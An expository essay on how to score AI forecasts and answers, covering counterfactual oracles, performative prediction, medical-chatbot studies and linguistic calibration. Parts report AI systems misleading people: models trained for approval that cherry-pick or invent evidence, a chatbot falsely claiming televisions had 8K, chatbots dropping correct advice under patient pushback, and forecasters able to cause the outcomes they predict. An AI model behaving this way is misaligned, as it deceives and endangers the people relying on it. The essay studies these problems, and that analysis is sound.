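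This limits what an answer can do but doesn't remove the incentive. Naming a company might still push up its share price. Armstrong and O'Rorke say that the worst questions for this design are those where an answer can make an unlikely possibility likely. Combining short answers also brings back the danger of long ones. If the owners consider messages of up to five bits safe, two AIs that supply five bits each could together produce a dangerous ten-bit message. The owners can prevent this by scoring each part of the answer before they ask for the next.

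### Training that never uses the effect

The counterfactual oracle is designed for an AI that searches for the answer that will score best, taking into account all the consequences of giving it. Some training methods never reward those consequences, and they don't need to hide any answers.

The simplest method is to train the AI on a fixed record, such as the old Polymarket questions. Everitt and colleagues expect that an AI trained this way will keep answering as if its answers had no effect, even after people start to act on them.

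Records go out of date, so developers retrain on newer events, which the AI's own forecasts may have influenced. In the worked case with a multiplier of 0.2, a forecast of 0.7 was the only accurate one. If the first version of the AI forecasts 0.9, the event happens with probability 0.74, so a second version trained on the new record forecasts 0.74. That forecast changes the probability to 0.708, which a third version then forecasts. Each retraining moves the forecast four-fifths of the remaining way to 0.7. An AI that accounted for its own effect would instead report about 0.767.

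The difference lies in what the training holds constant. Let f(p) again be the true probability after a forecast of p. A *performatively optimal* forecast is the p that maximises

> S(p, f(p)),

so changing the forecast also changes the outcome it is compared with. A *performatively stable* forecast p* is the best choice of p in

> S(p, f(p*)),

where the outcome probabilities stay as they are under p*. Under a strictly proper rule, the second expression is highest when p = f(p*), so a stable forecast has to be a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues describe several procedures that lead to such forecasts under suitable conditions, including repeated retraining and a version of gradient descent that treats the outcome probabilities as given. They also show that a prediction market gets close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight.

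This kind of honesty can still lead to a bad fixed point. In the bank-run example, repeated retraining from a first forecast of 0.5 leads to 0.1, and the bank probably survives. Starting from 0.7 leads to 0.9, and the bank probably fails. The training doesn't favour either result, so the outcome depends on the first forecast, which a developer may have chosen for no particular reason.

Retraining may also fail to converge. In Boeken's example, a forecast of 0.8 lowers the probability to 0.25, and a forecast of 0.25 lets it return to 0.8. The forecasts alternate between these two values for as long as retraining continues, and all of them are wrong.

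Some training on outcomes responds to the answer's effects. If a developer publishes several different forecasts and reinforces whichever score best, the training rewards forecasts that made the outcome easier to predict.

### How the incentive can come back

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the score. A present incentive is *hidden* if the learner wouldn't acquire that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training, and *revealed* if it would. Training on a fixed record hides the incentive to influence people, but the incentive is still present once the AI is in use. A change elsewhere in the training could reveal it.

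Researchers tested whether training would teach a program to make its later predictions easier by influencing what it had to predict. The program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict on the next step. Ordinary training passed the test by producing predictions near zero. The researchers then added *population-based training*, a common tuning method that trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned the bad prediction that made the next step easier. The measure of success was the same, but the selection process favoured copies that benefited from their own earlier influence.

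In a second test, the program played against its own previous move. Defecting gained half a point immediately but lost a full point on the next step. A program that optimises only the current step should defect, yet population-based training often produced cooperation. A standard learning method without outer selection also produced it, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The program's current move tended to match its previous one, which made cooperation look better than it was. Cooperation is harmless here, but the test shows that training on immediate rewards doesn't reliably stop a program from learning to improve future rewards.

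Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy, *context swapping*, which moves the copies between separate environments so that the benefits of each copy's influence go to another copy. In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, except that small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made the predictions more accurate but also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. When accuracy was equal, the extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker programs couldn't exploit the opportunity. The researchers built these environments to contain the incentive, so the experiments don't show how often it matters in real products.

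Developers do something similar when they run several versions of a forecaster and keep the one with the best live record. Even if each version were trained on a fixed record, this choice would favour versions whose forecasts happen to make events more predictable. The selection pressure may be weak, since each version would need roughly 50,000 questions before the gain of 0.0027 in the worked case was two standard errors above chance. A small forecasting company would never notice the gain, but a service with millions of users might unintentionally select for such versions.

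Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a company building a machine to predict everything. An intern points out that once everyone uses the machine, it will shape events as well as observe them. The story also compares the inside of a learned predictor to a prediction market, where a trader who can cause an unlikely event profits by betting on it first. Training that gives more weight to whichever parts of a system predicted well might similarly favour parts that help cause what they predict. This is a conjecture about what might form inside a trained system, whereas researchers have observed the outer selection in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

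One proposal draws on both kinds of method. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, argues for a *Scientist AI* that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Its training objective would not depend on its interactions with the real world, and people would ask it counterfactual questions. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

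Persuasion is one of the dangers the proposal addresses. According to the paper, an AI with its own goals could build someone's trust and then nudge them towards whichever of two actions favours its plan. The proposal also aims for a design that would become safer with more computing power, whereas it predicts that AI agents would become more dangerous. These are aims for a research programme, and the paper doesn't establish that a trained system would meet them. The results of Krueger and colleagues suggest that an independent training objective wouldn't be enough, because developers would also have to avoid choosing between versions based on how events turned out after people had read the answers.

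### The reason to be clear disappears too

Manipulation and explanation both work by changing what the asker believes. If neither that change nor anything it causes can affect the score, the AI gains nothing by misleading the asker or by helping them understand.

Suppose the AI can word a forecast in three ways, and the judge reads all of them as a probability of 0.7. The first leads the asker to believe the probability is 0.7. The second leads them to believe it is 0.95, because they take it to mean near-certainty. The third frightens them into selling their shares. The judge gives all three the same score if an erasure occurs, and zero if it doesn't. The reward therefore can't favour the first wording unless it also depends on how the wording affects a reader.

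The same is true of training on a fixed record, where the AI's output is scored against a label and no asker is involved. Both families of methods score every question like the one about tomorrow's rain, where the AI gained nothing by changing the asker.

Differences that the judge detects still affect the score, so training shapes the answer to suit the judge. In the share-price example, the best-scoring answer is 100, even though the only possible prices are 80 and 120. "Either 80 or 120, with equal chances" would tell an investor much more, but a judge that compares one number with the eventual price can't take that extra information into account. An asker who reads "100" might well conclude that the price will be stable, though the AI hasn't lied and the score doesn't count this misunderstanding against the answer.

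Krueger and colleagues point out that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them incidentally, because it doesn't necessarily have an incentive to preserve them. Similarly, an AI with no incentive to mislead people may mislead them by accident, and nothing in its score would correct this.

For numbers and short lists, developers can largely get clarity without relying on the score for it. The asker can require a probability in a standard format, and the owners of a low-bandwidth oracle can write clear answers for it to choose from. Armstrong and O'Rorke also allow several questions in one episode, with a reward that adds up the individual scores. The investor could then ask how likely the price is to be below 90, between 90 and 110, and above 110. Honest answers of 50%, 0% and 50% would clear up the misunderstanding.

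This works only if the asker knows what to ask. Someone who asks ten good questions about a medicine may not think to ask about a dangerous interaction. A helpful pharmacist would mention it unprompted, but scoring an AI only on those ten answers doesn't reward it for doing so. The longer and more open-ended the answer, the more the asker depends on the AI to decide what to include and how to explain it.

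Clear writing might also survive as a habit, because language models first learn by imitating text that people mostly wrote to be understood. Later training on a score needn't destroy this habit, but the score wouldn't maintain it either. The gibberish from one of Turtel and colleagues' models shows that text can deteriorate when the score covers only the final probability, but it is weak evidence about forecasting models in general because unstable training may have caused it.

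Developers could add a separate reward for readability. If the reward covers only style, such as short sentences and familiar words, a misleading answer can earn it as easily as an informative one. If people rate how clear an answer seems, that part of the score becomes an approval objective. Developers could also leave the AI's answers as they are and have another system explain them, but they would then need a way to score the explanations.

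The cut could also come one arrow later in the chain, after someone reads the answer. The reader would be kept in isolation, unable to act on the answer or tell anyone about it, until the outcome was known. The score would compare the reader's belief with that outcome. Clearer answers would score higher, and the AI couldn't move a share price through a reader who has no contact with the market. But this objective would be asker-graded, so the AI would gain from any method that brought the reader's belief closer to the truth, even an unfair one.

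## Correct answers that the asker does not take in

A world-graded objective doesn't penalise a correct answer that leaves the asker with a false belief, and there are several ways this can happen.

One possibility is that the AI answered a question the asker didn't mean. Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem* describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet and got the suggestion to replace table salt with sodium bromide. He did so and ended up in hospital with bromide poisoning, hallucinations and paranoia. Sodium bromide contains no chloride, so the suggestion fits the literal question, but he presumably meant something he could safely eat. (His doctors couldn't see the conversation, so the exact wording is uncertain.)

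The AI also chooses which true statements to include. Suppose someone asks about a cold remedy and the AI answers, "Nine in ten people who take it are better within a week. No trial has found serious side effects." Both sentences could be true even if nine in ten people recover within a week without the remedy and no trial has looked for side effects. The asker will probably conclude that the remedy is effective and safe, and a grader that checks each claim separately will give the answer full marks.

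People often fail to notice when an accurate answer doesn't fit their task. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks and showed them prepared AI replies. Some replies were factually accurate but broke a requirement of the task, such as one recommending a smart lock that would take two weeks to arrive when it had to be installed within one. When the AI had asked no questions beforehand, participants accepted 39% of these replies unchanged, even though the requirements were on the screen beside them. A grader with the same list of requirements could have caught the lock mistake, but not if the asker had never mentioned the deadline.

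Wording can also mislead, as when a patient takes a "positive" biopsy result as good news. And a reader can understand an answer but misjudge how reliable it is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, illustrate this with a model that gives its answer a 0.46 probability of being correct and a reader who, after seeing the model's explanation, gives it 0.95.

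### What patients took from their conversations

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much information is lost between an AI and its users. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

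Three groups each used one AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and could send it as many messages as they liked. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

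| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentions one in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group did better than all three. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the AI users, which implies that it named one in at most about 48% of responses.

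The average falls from 94.9% in the first row to 68.6% in the second, and this drop arises in the conversation between the asker and the AI. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out important information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person whose scenario described gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

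Missing information is only part of the explanation, though. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario came from bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to the emergency room. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from *The New York Times*. But a careful doctor would have asked the first participant how the headache started.

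The larger of the two drops, from 68.6% to below 34.5%, occurs when information passes from the AI back to the asker. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which only 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants then named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were on the list, so they did little better than if they had picked from the AI's suggestions at random. The models therefore caused some of this loss, because they often mentioned a right answer among wrong ones and participants couldn't tell which it was. A world-graded score would have captured part of this problem if it penalised wrong suggestions, but not if it measured only whether a relevant condition appeared.

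The result is less dramatic for the choice of what to do, which arguably matters more to a patient. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Participants chose it in about 43%, and the AI users did not differ significantly from the control group. The participants were also only imagining their symptoms. And someone who rightly decides to go to hospital has still learned the most important thing, even if they can't name meningitis.

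The study is strong evidence, however, that a model's good test scores don't guarantee informed users. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about conditions where participants using them scored below 20%. When the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient instead, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did well on different scenarios.

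### Newer models and better questions

Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but are unsure whether the people who use them will too. Later studies mostly concern what the AI learns from the asker.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom checker built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information, mainly by asking follow-up questions. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, counted a diagnosis as correct if it was among the AI's five best guesses. By that measure, the four versions that drew out more information were on average 27.57% more accurate than the one led by the user. Those that followed the standard questions doctors learn to ask were right 77.5% of the time, compared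 with 72.1% for those that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

This score is world-graded, since it compares the AI's list with a diagnosis that the user later reported from a doctor. It still rewards good questions, because an AI that never learns where the pain is will probably get the diagnosis wrong. A world-graded objective can therefore account for information that the asker fails to give the AI, as long as developers score the AI on conversations with real askers instead of complete written cases. It doesn't account for information in the answer that the asker fails to take in. The accuracy that Breda and colleagues report would have been the same if no user had understood the list.

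They attribute most of the drop that Bean and colleagues found to laypeople giving incomplete or mistaken information. The figures don't support this, because about 26 percentage points of the drop came from such information, while at least 34 came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

Newer models also may not ask questions unless told to. Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) describes a study in which six models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted replies to real patients' messages for doctors to review. Doctors often asked when the pain had started or how bad it was, while the models tended to go straight to a diagnosis.

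The advice itself can be wrong even when the AI has all the details. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied each in 16 ways. In 52% of the emergencies, the system recommended care that was not urgent enough. In borderline cases, its recommendations shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. Ordinary scoring against the world would detect these errors.

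None of these studies measured what patients concluded, so they don't show whether askers take in more of the correct answers that newer models give. Interviewing the asker might even make them take in less. In half of the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the AI asked two questions about the participant's preferences before it replied. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds reading the reply, compared with 81 seconds without the questions. They felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they accepted 52% of the flawed replies instead of 39%.

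They also accepted more of the correct replies, 76% instead of 61%, so the questions seem to have made people more accepting in general rather than better at telling good replies from bad. Part of the increase may have come from replies that matched participants' preferences better, because they took account of what participants had said. But participants were especially likely to miss mistakes on the topics the AI had asked about, accepting 60% of replies with a mistake there and 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere. An AI that learns more about the asker can give a better answer, but the asker may then check it less carefully.

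### How sure readers are

Steyvers and colleagues studied whether readers can tell how reliable an answer is. Their 301 participants, all in the United States, saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, but did not show participants those probabilities. Participants read the model's explanation and estimated the chance that its answer was right.

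The models' confidence and the participants' confidence can be compared by how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own confidence scored 75% for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 78% for GPT-4o, while the participants' confidence scored only about 59% or 60% for all three. The models' internal numbers therefore contained information about reliability that was mostly missing from their explanations. Participants also tended to be too confident overall on multiple-choice questions.

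A second experiment varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. The longest explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest were a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their success rate in the same comparison was 54% with the longest explanations and 57% with the shortest, a difference that could be chance.

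Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and a longer explanation raises the reader's confidence in it from 0.6 to 0.8. The expected Brier loss on the reader's belief rises from 0.26 to 0.34, but the score for the answer doesn't change.

Some of this loss is easy to repair. Readers responded strongly to phrases such as "I am not sure", so Steyvers and colleagues examined what would happen if the phrase always matched the model's real confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. Readers' confidence then followed the answers' accuracy more closely and separated right answers from wrong ones better. A developer could match phrases to the model's confidence in this way without scoring any reader's beliefs. Readers' own answers to the questions didn't improve, though, probably because a non-expert who knows that an answer is doubtful still doesn't know which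 answer is right.

### When training makes text harder to follow

Training an AI only to be correct can make its text less clear. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for reaching the right answer. It became much better at the problems, but it started solving each one in several ways, and its solutions grew longer. Later in training, most of the text was unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

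The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. People could do this reliably with solutions from before the training. They were slower and made more mistakes with solutions from the trained model, especially on problems that the model often got wrong, where a human check would be most useful.

To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues added a much smaller model, the *verifier*, which read each solution and estimated whether it was correct. The larger model had two roles. As a "helpful prover", it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct, and as a "sneaky prover", it earned them for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as correct. The researchers repeatedly retrained the verifier on the new solutions, which made it harder to fool. By the end, people could check the helpful solutions about as well as those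 from before training. The model also solved many more problems than it had at the start, though fewer than the version trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap in accuracy a *legibility tax*.

The method depended on the verifier's size. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the larger model's computing power made training unstable, and one of equal size led to accurate but unclear solutions. The researchers also had the right answer to every problem, which let them reward the two roles correctly. They measured whether people could spot errors in a solution, not whether people learned anything from it.

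They suggest that a model might avoid the tax by keeping its working separate from the solution it presents. Many later models do something like this, writing a long chain of reasoning before a shorter answer. The working then needn't confuse the asker even if it is unintelligible, but scoring only correctness still doesn't reward a clear answer.

There is slight evidence of a similar conflict in finished products. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated chatbots' replies to questions like those patients ask. The more accurate and complete the doctors found ChatGPT's replies, the harder the laypeople found them to understand. For Gemini, laypeople placed more trust in the replies that doctors considered accurate. These patterns may not hold up with more raters. The ChatGPT correlation also doesn't show that training for accuracy made the replies harder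 to understand, since complete replies may be harder just because they explain more.

### Can askers make up the difference?

A defender of world-graded scoring could accept these findings and argue that an asker who finds an answer unclear can ask another question. Bean and colleagues' participants could do this, and some benefited. In one conversation about kidney-stone pain, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the participant redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

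This works only if the asker notices something is wrong. The patient who takes "positive" as good news has no reason to ask what it means, and neither does the person who now believes the cold remedy works. People may also overestimate how carefully they check. Of the 180 participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves when they used AI.

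A chatbot can also replace a good answer with a worse one after follow-up messages. Mediafax's *AI îi face pe plac pacientului*, a Romanian news report, describes a British study of five free chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The researchers created seven fictional patients with signs of sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. In 350 conversations the patient accepted the advice to get a medical assessment, and the chatbots maintained it every time. In another 350 the patient had the same symptoms but insisted they weren't serious, and the chatbots maintained the advice in only 225, or 64%. For a patient who had already fallen asleep at the wheel, the figure was 32%. Because the chatbots' first answers were right, scoring the last reply instead of the first would have detected the failure, without measuring anyone's beliefs.

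Another defence is that experts can interpret the answers. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports on 98 patients who used a medical AI from Google before an appointment. Clinicians monitored the conversations and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they clarified medical points in five cases. In 44 cases, the patient's own doctor could read a transcript before the appointment and correct any misunderstanding in person. This is a good arrangement for a clinic, but it needs a clinician to watch each conversation, and the man who took sodium bromide had no one doing that.

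Expertise also doesn't guarantee that someone will use an answer well. Bean and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors working with an AI did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both did worse than the AI alone. They also cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without, and the AI alone again did better. An expert is less likely to misread the terms in an answer, but may still reject a correct answer or give it too little weight.

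The third defence is the strongest where it applies. Many uses need only a number or a choice from a short list, and the reader may be a program. If an irrigation system waters a field whenever the chance of rain is below 30%, it uses the forecast as stated, and nothing is lost through wording or misplaced trust. A trader who puts a probability into a spreadsheet does nearly the same. For these users, scoring the number against the outcome captures almost everything that matters, provided the question was the right one. The irrigation system needs a forecast for the field, so one for the nearest city would be wrong for it even if perfectly calibrated.

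The loss is also likely to be small when a person asks a precise question with a short answer, such as the boiling point of ethanol, or when they can easily test the result. A programmer who asks for a function can run it, although that may not reveal a rare bug. Specialists asking within their own field usually know which details to give and what a complete answer should contain. They also know enough to distrust an answer that sounds too certain.

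The loss is probably greatest for laypeople with open-ended problems, who don't know which details matter, which suggestion to take seriously or what to ask next. Questions about symptoms are often open-ended in this way, and they aren't rare. According to research that Breda and colleagues cite, up to one in five questions to chatbots is about medicine, and nearly 20% of health conversations with chatbots involve assessing symptoms or discussing a condition.

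## Scoring the asker's beliefs after the answer

An asker-graded objective has to turn a text into a belief before it can score anything. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, write this step as a function. Someone reads a text z and has a question x. The probabilities they then give to the possible answers are f(x, z), and the paper calls f the *reader*. If y is the true answer and S is a proper scoring rule, the AI's score is

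> S(f(x, z), y).

A world-graded objective instead scores the AI's own forecast p, giving S(p, y). If the reader adopts p exactly, then f(x, z) = p and the two scores match on every question. In that case there is no reason to measure the asker's beliefs. The choice between the objectives matters when readers misunderstand an answer, distrust it or stop halfway through.

For a yes-or-no question under the Brier rule, the AI's expected loss on the asker's belief f is again (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Scoring the AI's stated answer against the world leaves out the first term, the error that arises between the AI and the asker. Suppose an asker starts at 0.4 and always moves halfway to the AI's stated estimate. If the AI believes 0.7 and says so, the asker ends at 0.55, with an expected loss of 0.0225 + 0.21, or about 0.23. The AI could bring them to 0.7 only by saying "100%". That would cut the expected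 loss on the asker's belief to 0.21, but raise the expected loss on the stated forecast from 0.21 to 0.30. No single number is best under both objectives for this asker. Exaggerating for the asker's benefit also looks a lot like manipulation.

The text and the question can also come at different times. In an example from Band and colleagues, a doctor asks an AI for a clinical note and later has to decide which disease the patient has. One text may serve many such questions, so a developer has to choose a sample of them to score. Band and colleagues also assume that the text doesn't affect the true answer, so their method is meant for questions like the one about tomorrow's rain, not the one about the bank.

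### Scoring the improvement

A well-informed asker may have known the answer all along, in which case the AI deserves no credit for their accurate belief. To allow for this, a developer can measure the belief b that the asker held beforehand and score the difference:

> improvement = (b − y)² − (f − y)².

Suppose a claim has probability 0.8 and the asker's estimate moves from 0.5 to 0.8. Their expected Brier loss falls from 0.25 to 0.16, an improvement of 0.09. An asker whose estimate was already 0.8 also ends with a loss of 0.16, but with no improvement.

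When the answer can't affect the outcome, it can't affect the earlier loss either, so both versions favour the same answer to a given asker. The two versions differ when a developer compares systems that served different people, or when a system chooses what to talk about. A system scored on improvement scores highest by telling people things they don't already know. The developer has to measure b before the AI says anything, because otherwise the AI could raise its score by confusing the asker first.

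The expected improvement is (b − p)² − (f − p)². The term p(1 − p) cancels, as it did in Hudson's contest between advisers, but here the AI's answer is compared with the asker's earlier belief instead of another adviser's answer. This doesn't solve the bank problem. If a depositor initially puts the chance of failure at 0.5, an honest answer that leaves both their belief and the actual chance at 0.7 scores an improvement of 0.04. An answer that causes a panic and brings both to 0.95 scores 0.20.

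### Why approval is a different target

Approval is easy to confuse with understanding because both depend on the asker's state of mind, but approval involves no comparison with the truth. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured what can happen when models are trained for approval. One model, which chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, was trained further on a reward that imitated human judgements. Another model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because human checkers mostly tried a few simple cases. People then judged outputs from before and after the training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

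| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, chatbot users' preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Passage questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely changed. Guessing between two answers gives an error rate of 50%, so the evaluators in the second row did worse than chance after reading the trained model's arguments. According to Wen and colleagues, the model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence, and the programs had become harder to read.

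The passages were about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long, far too long to read in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. With more time they would presumably have made fewer mistakes. But many askers are in the same position, because they ask an AI about things they can't easily check for themselves. An evaluator who ends up 75% confident in a wrong answer counts as a success under an approval objective but gives the AI a Brier loss of 0.56 under an asker-graded one.

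Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later found a similar pattern and tried to correct it in *RLHS*. They trained chatbots to advise simulated customers who couldn't see the products' details. A customer scored −1 for buying something that didn't meet their requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on the price. Training on ratings given straight after the conversation made customers more satisfied, but their average score fell below zero. In one conversation, a chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, though none on offer did.

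Liang and colleagues then delayed the rating until a language model had simulated what the customer would discover after buying. The customer rated the chatbot with that knowledge. Satisfaction and real results now rose together, and the method also did better in a study with human participants. The objective is still the customer's approval, though the customer is better informed. A customer who misunderstood everything but happened to pick a good television would still give a high rating.

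### Training text for what a reader will believe

Band and colleagues trained a language model by scoring the beliefs readers formed from its answers. When a language model lacks the information to answer a question, it tends either to state a falsehood without hedging or to decline to answer. Often the asker would learn more from "probably A, about 60%, though B and C are possible". Band and colleagues call a model *linguistically calibrated* for a particular reader if that reader makes calibrated forecasts after reading its texts.

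They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, in four steps:

1. They took trivia questions with known answers and had another model turn each into an open request, such as "Write a paragraph about" the subject.
2. Llama wrote eight paragraphs for each request. Claude 2 merged them into one summary, with a stated confidence for each claim that depended on how many of the paragraphs made it. If seven of the eight named the same band, for example, the summary would give that band close to 90%. Llama then learned from about 10,000 such summaries to write this way at the first attempt.
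3. Claude read a further set of texts and forecast the answers to the original questions. Two smaller models learned to imitate it. One lists the answers that a text proposes, and the other gives each of them a probability. Together they form the *reader model*.
4. Llama wrote new texts, the reader model turned them into forecasts, and Llama earned more reward the more probability the forecast gave to the true answer.

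The full reward in the last step is

> log f(x, z)_y − λ |1 − Σ f(x, z)_y′| − β log(π(z) / π₀(z)).

The first term is the logarithmic score. It is −0.29 if the reader gives the true answer a probability of 0.75, and −3.0 if the reader gives it 0.05.

The second term is needed because the reader model assigns each answer a probability separately, so the probabilities may not add up to one. Without the term, a text could raise its score by making several incompatible answers all look certain. Band and colleagues prove that any λ above 1 makes the rule strictly proper again, and they used λ = 5. At that value, a text that inflates every probability by 1% gains about 0.01 from the first term and loses 0.05 from the second.

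The last term penalises drift from the model produced in the second step, by comparing the text's probability under that model, π₀(z), with its probability under the model in training, π(z). Without this penalty, training might find strange texts that get good forecasts from the reader model but mean little to a person. World-graded training on a forecast doesn't have this weakness. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) points out that its own rewards aren't learned proxies, because each is a proper scoring rule applied directly to the model's forecast. Band and colleagues also use an exact scoring rule, but they apply it to a program's guess at the reader's belief.

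To score the decisions people make with forecasts, a developer would have to track each asker to find out how their decisions went. Scoring the forecasts for calibration is a reasonable substitute, because someone with calibrated forecasts can correctly estimate how well each way of deciding would work out on average.

### How well it worked

For comparison, Band and colleagues trained another version of Llama that was rewarded only for getting the right answer into the paragraph, an objective that scores answers against the world. They tested all versions on trivia questions, with human readers and with Claude as a simulated reader. Lower calibration error is better.

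| Training | Accuracy, human readers | Calibration error, human readers | Accuracy, simulated reader | Calibration error, simulated reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | 59.6% | 0.404 | 63.3% | 0.367 |
| Summaries only | 57.4% | 0.163 | 61.0% | 0.166 |
| Summaries, then the reader's score | 60.1% | 0.116 | 64.7% | 0.108 |

The answers from the model in the first row express no uncertainty, and readers believed them. Readers were right 59.6% of the time but almost always certain, which produces an error of 0.404.

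Most of the improvement had already happened by the second row, before the reward took anyone's beliefs into account. Learning to state a confidence reduced the error to 0.163, and scoring the reader's beliefs reduced it further to 0.116. With human readers, the uncertainty ranges of these two figures overlap, but the results from the simulated reader, which covered more than 11,000 questions, leave little doubt that the second drop is real. The second drop was larger on science exam questions, which the model hadn't trained on, where the error fell from 0.313 to 0.213.

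The researchers also asked for short biographies, another task the model hadn't trained on, and measured the error claim by claim. The error fell from 0.601 for the version trained on right answers to 0.266, and the share of correct claims rose from 40% to 47%. Band and colleagues attribute at least part of that rise to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. Stated doubt doesn't help much either if the truth isn't among the options. For example, the model wrote that it was uncertain whether the racing-car designer Rory Byrne was born in Ireland or Scotland, but he is South African.

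The human test is weaker evidence about askers than it first appears. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, because they wanted to study people who rely heavily on the model. They also gave readers the correct answer along with the text, because the task included marking whether the text's leading answer was right. The readers were therefore reporting how confident the text sounded, not what they had come to believe. The readers were also atypical. Of 117 applicants, 32 interpreted a first example as the researchers intended, and 15 of those did the main work after a longer test. The researchers later removed five whose interpretations no longer agreed with Claude's.

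The remaining readers agreed well with each other about the final model's confidence (a correlation of 0.89) but less well with Claude (0.63). Most of the model's confidence statements were percentages or similarly plain, so they were easy to read. Steyvers and colleagues found that people also respond to things like the length of an explanation, and we can learn little about that from a test of how people read percentages.

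### Later versions of the method

Later researchers still try to match a text's apparent confidence to its accuracy, but often without reinforcement learning. *Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) extends this aim to systems that look up documents before answering. It trains a forecasting function so that the confidence assigned to decisions made with the documents matches how often those decisions are correct. The method requires synthetic training data and some extra computation.

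*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) makes a model's answers less specific so that they are right more often. A model that isn't sure a bridge opened in 1937 can say "in the 1930s" instead. How useful the vaguer answer is depends on what the asker wants to know, which a score for the answer alone can't take into account. The decade is enough for someone writing a history of the 1930s, but someone planning the bridge's centenary needs the year.

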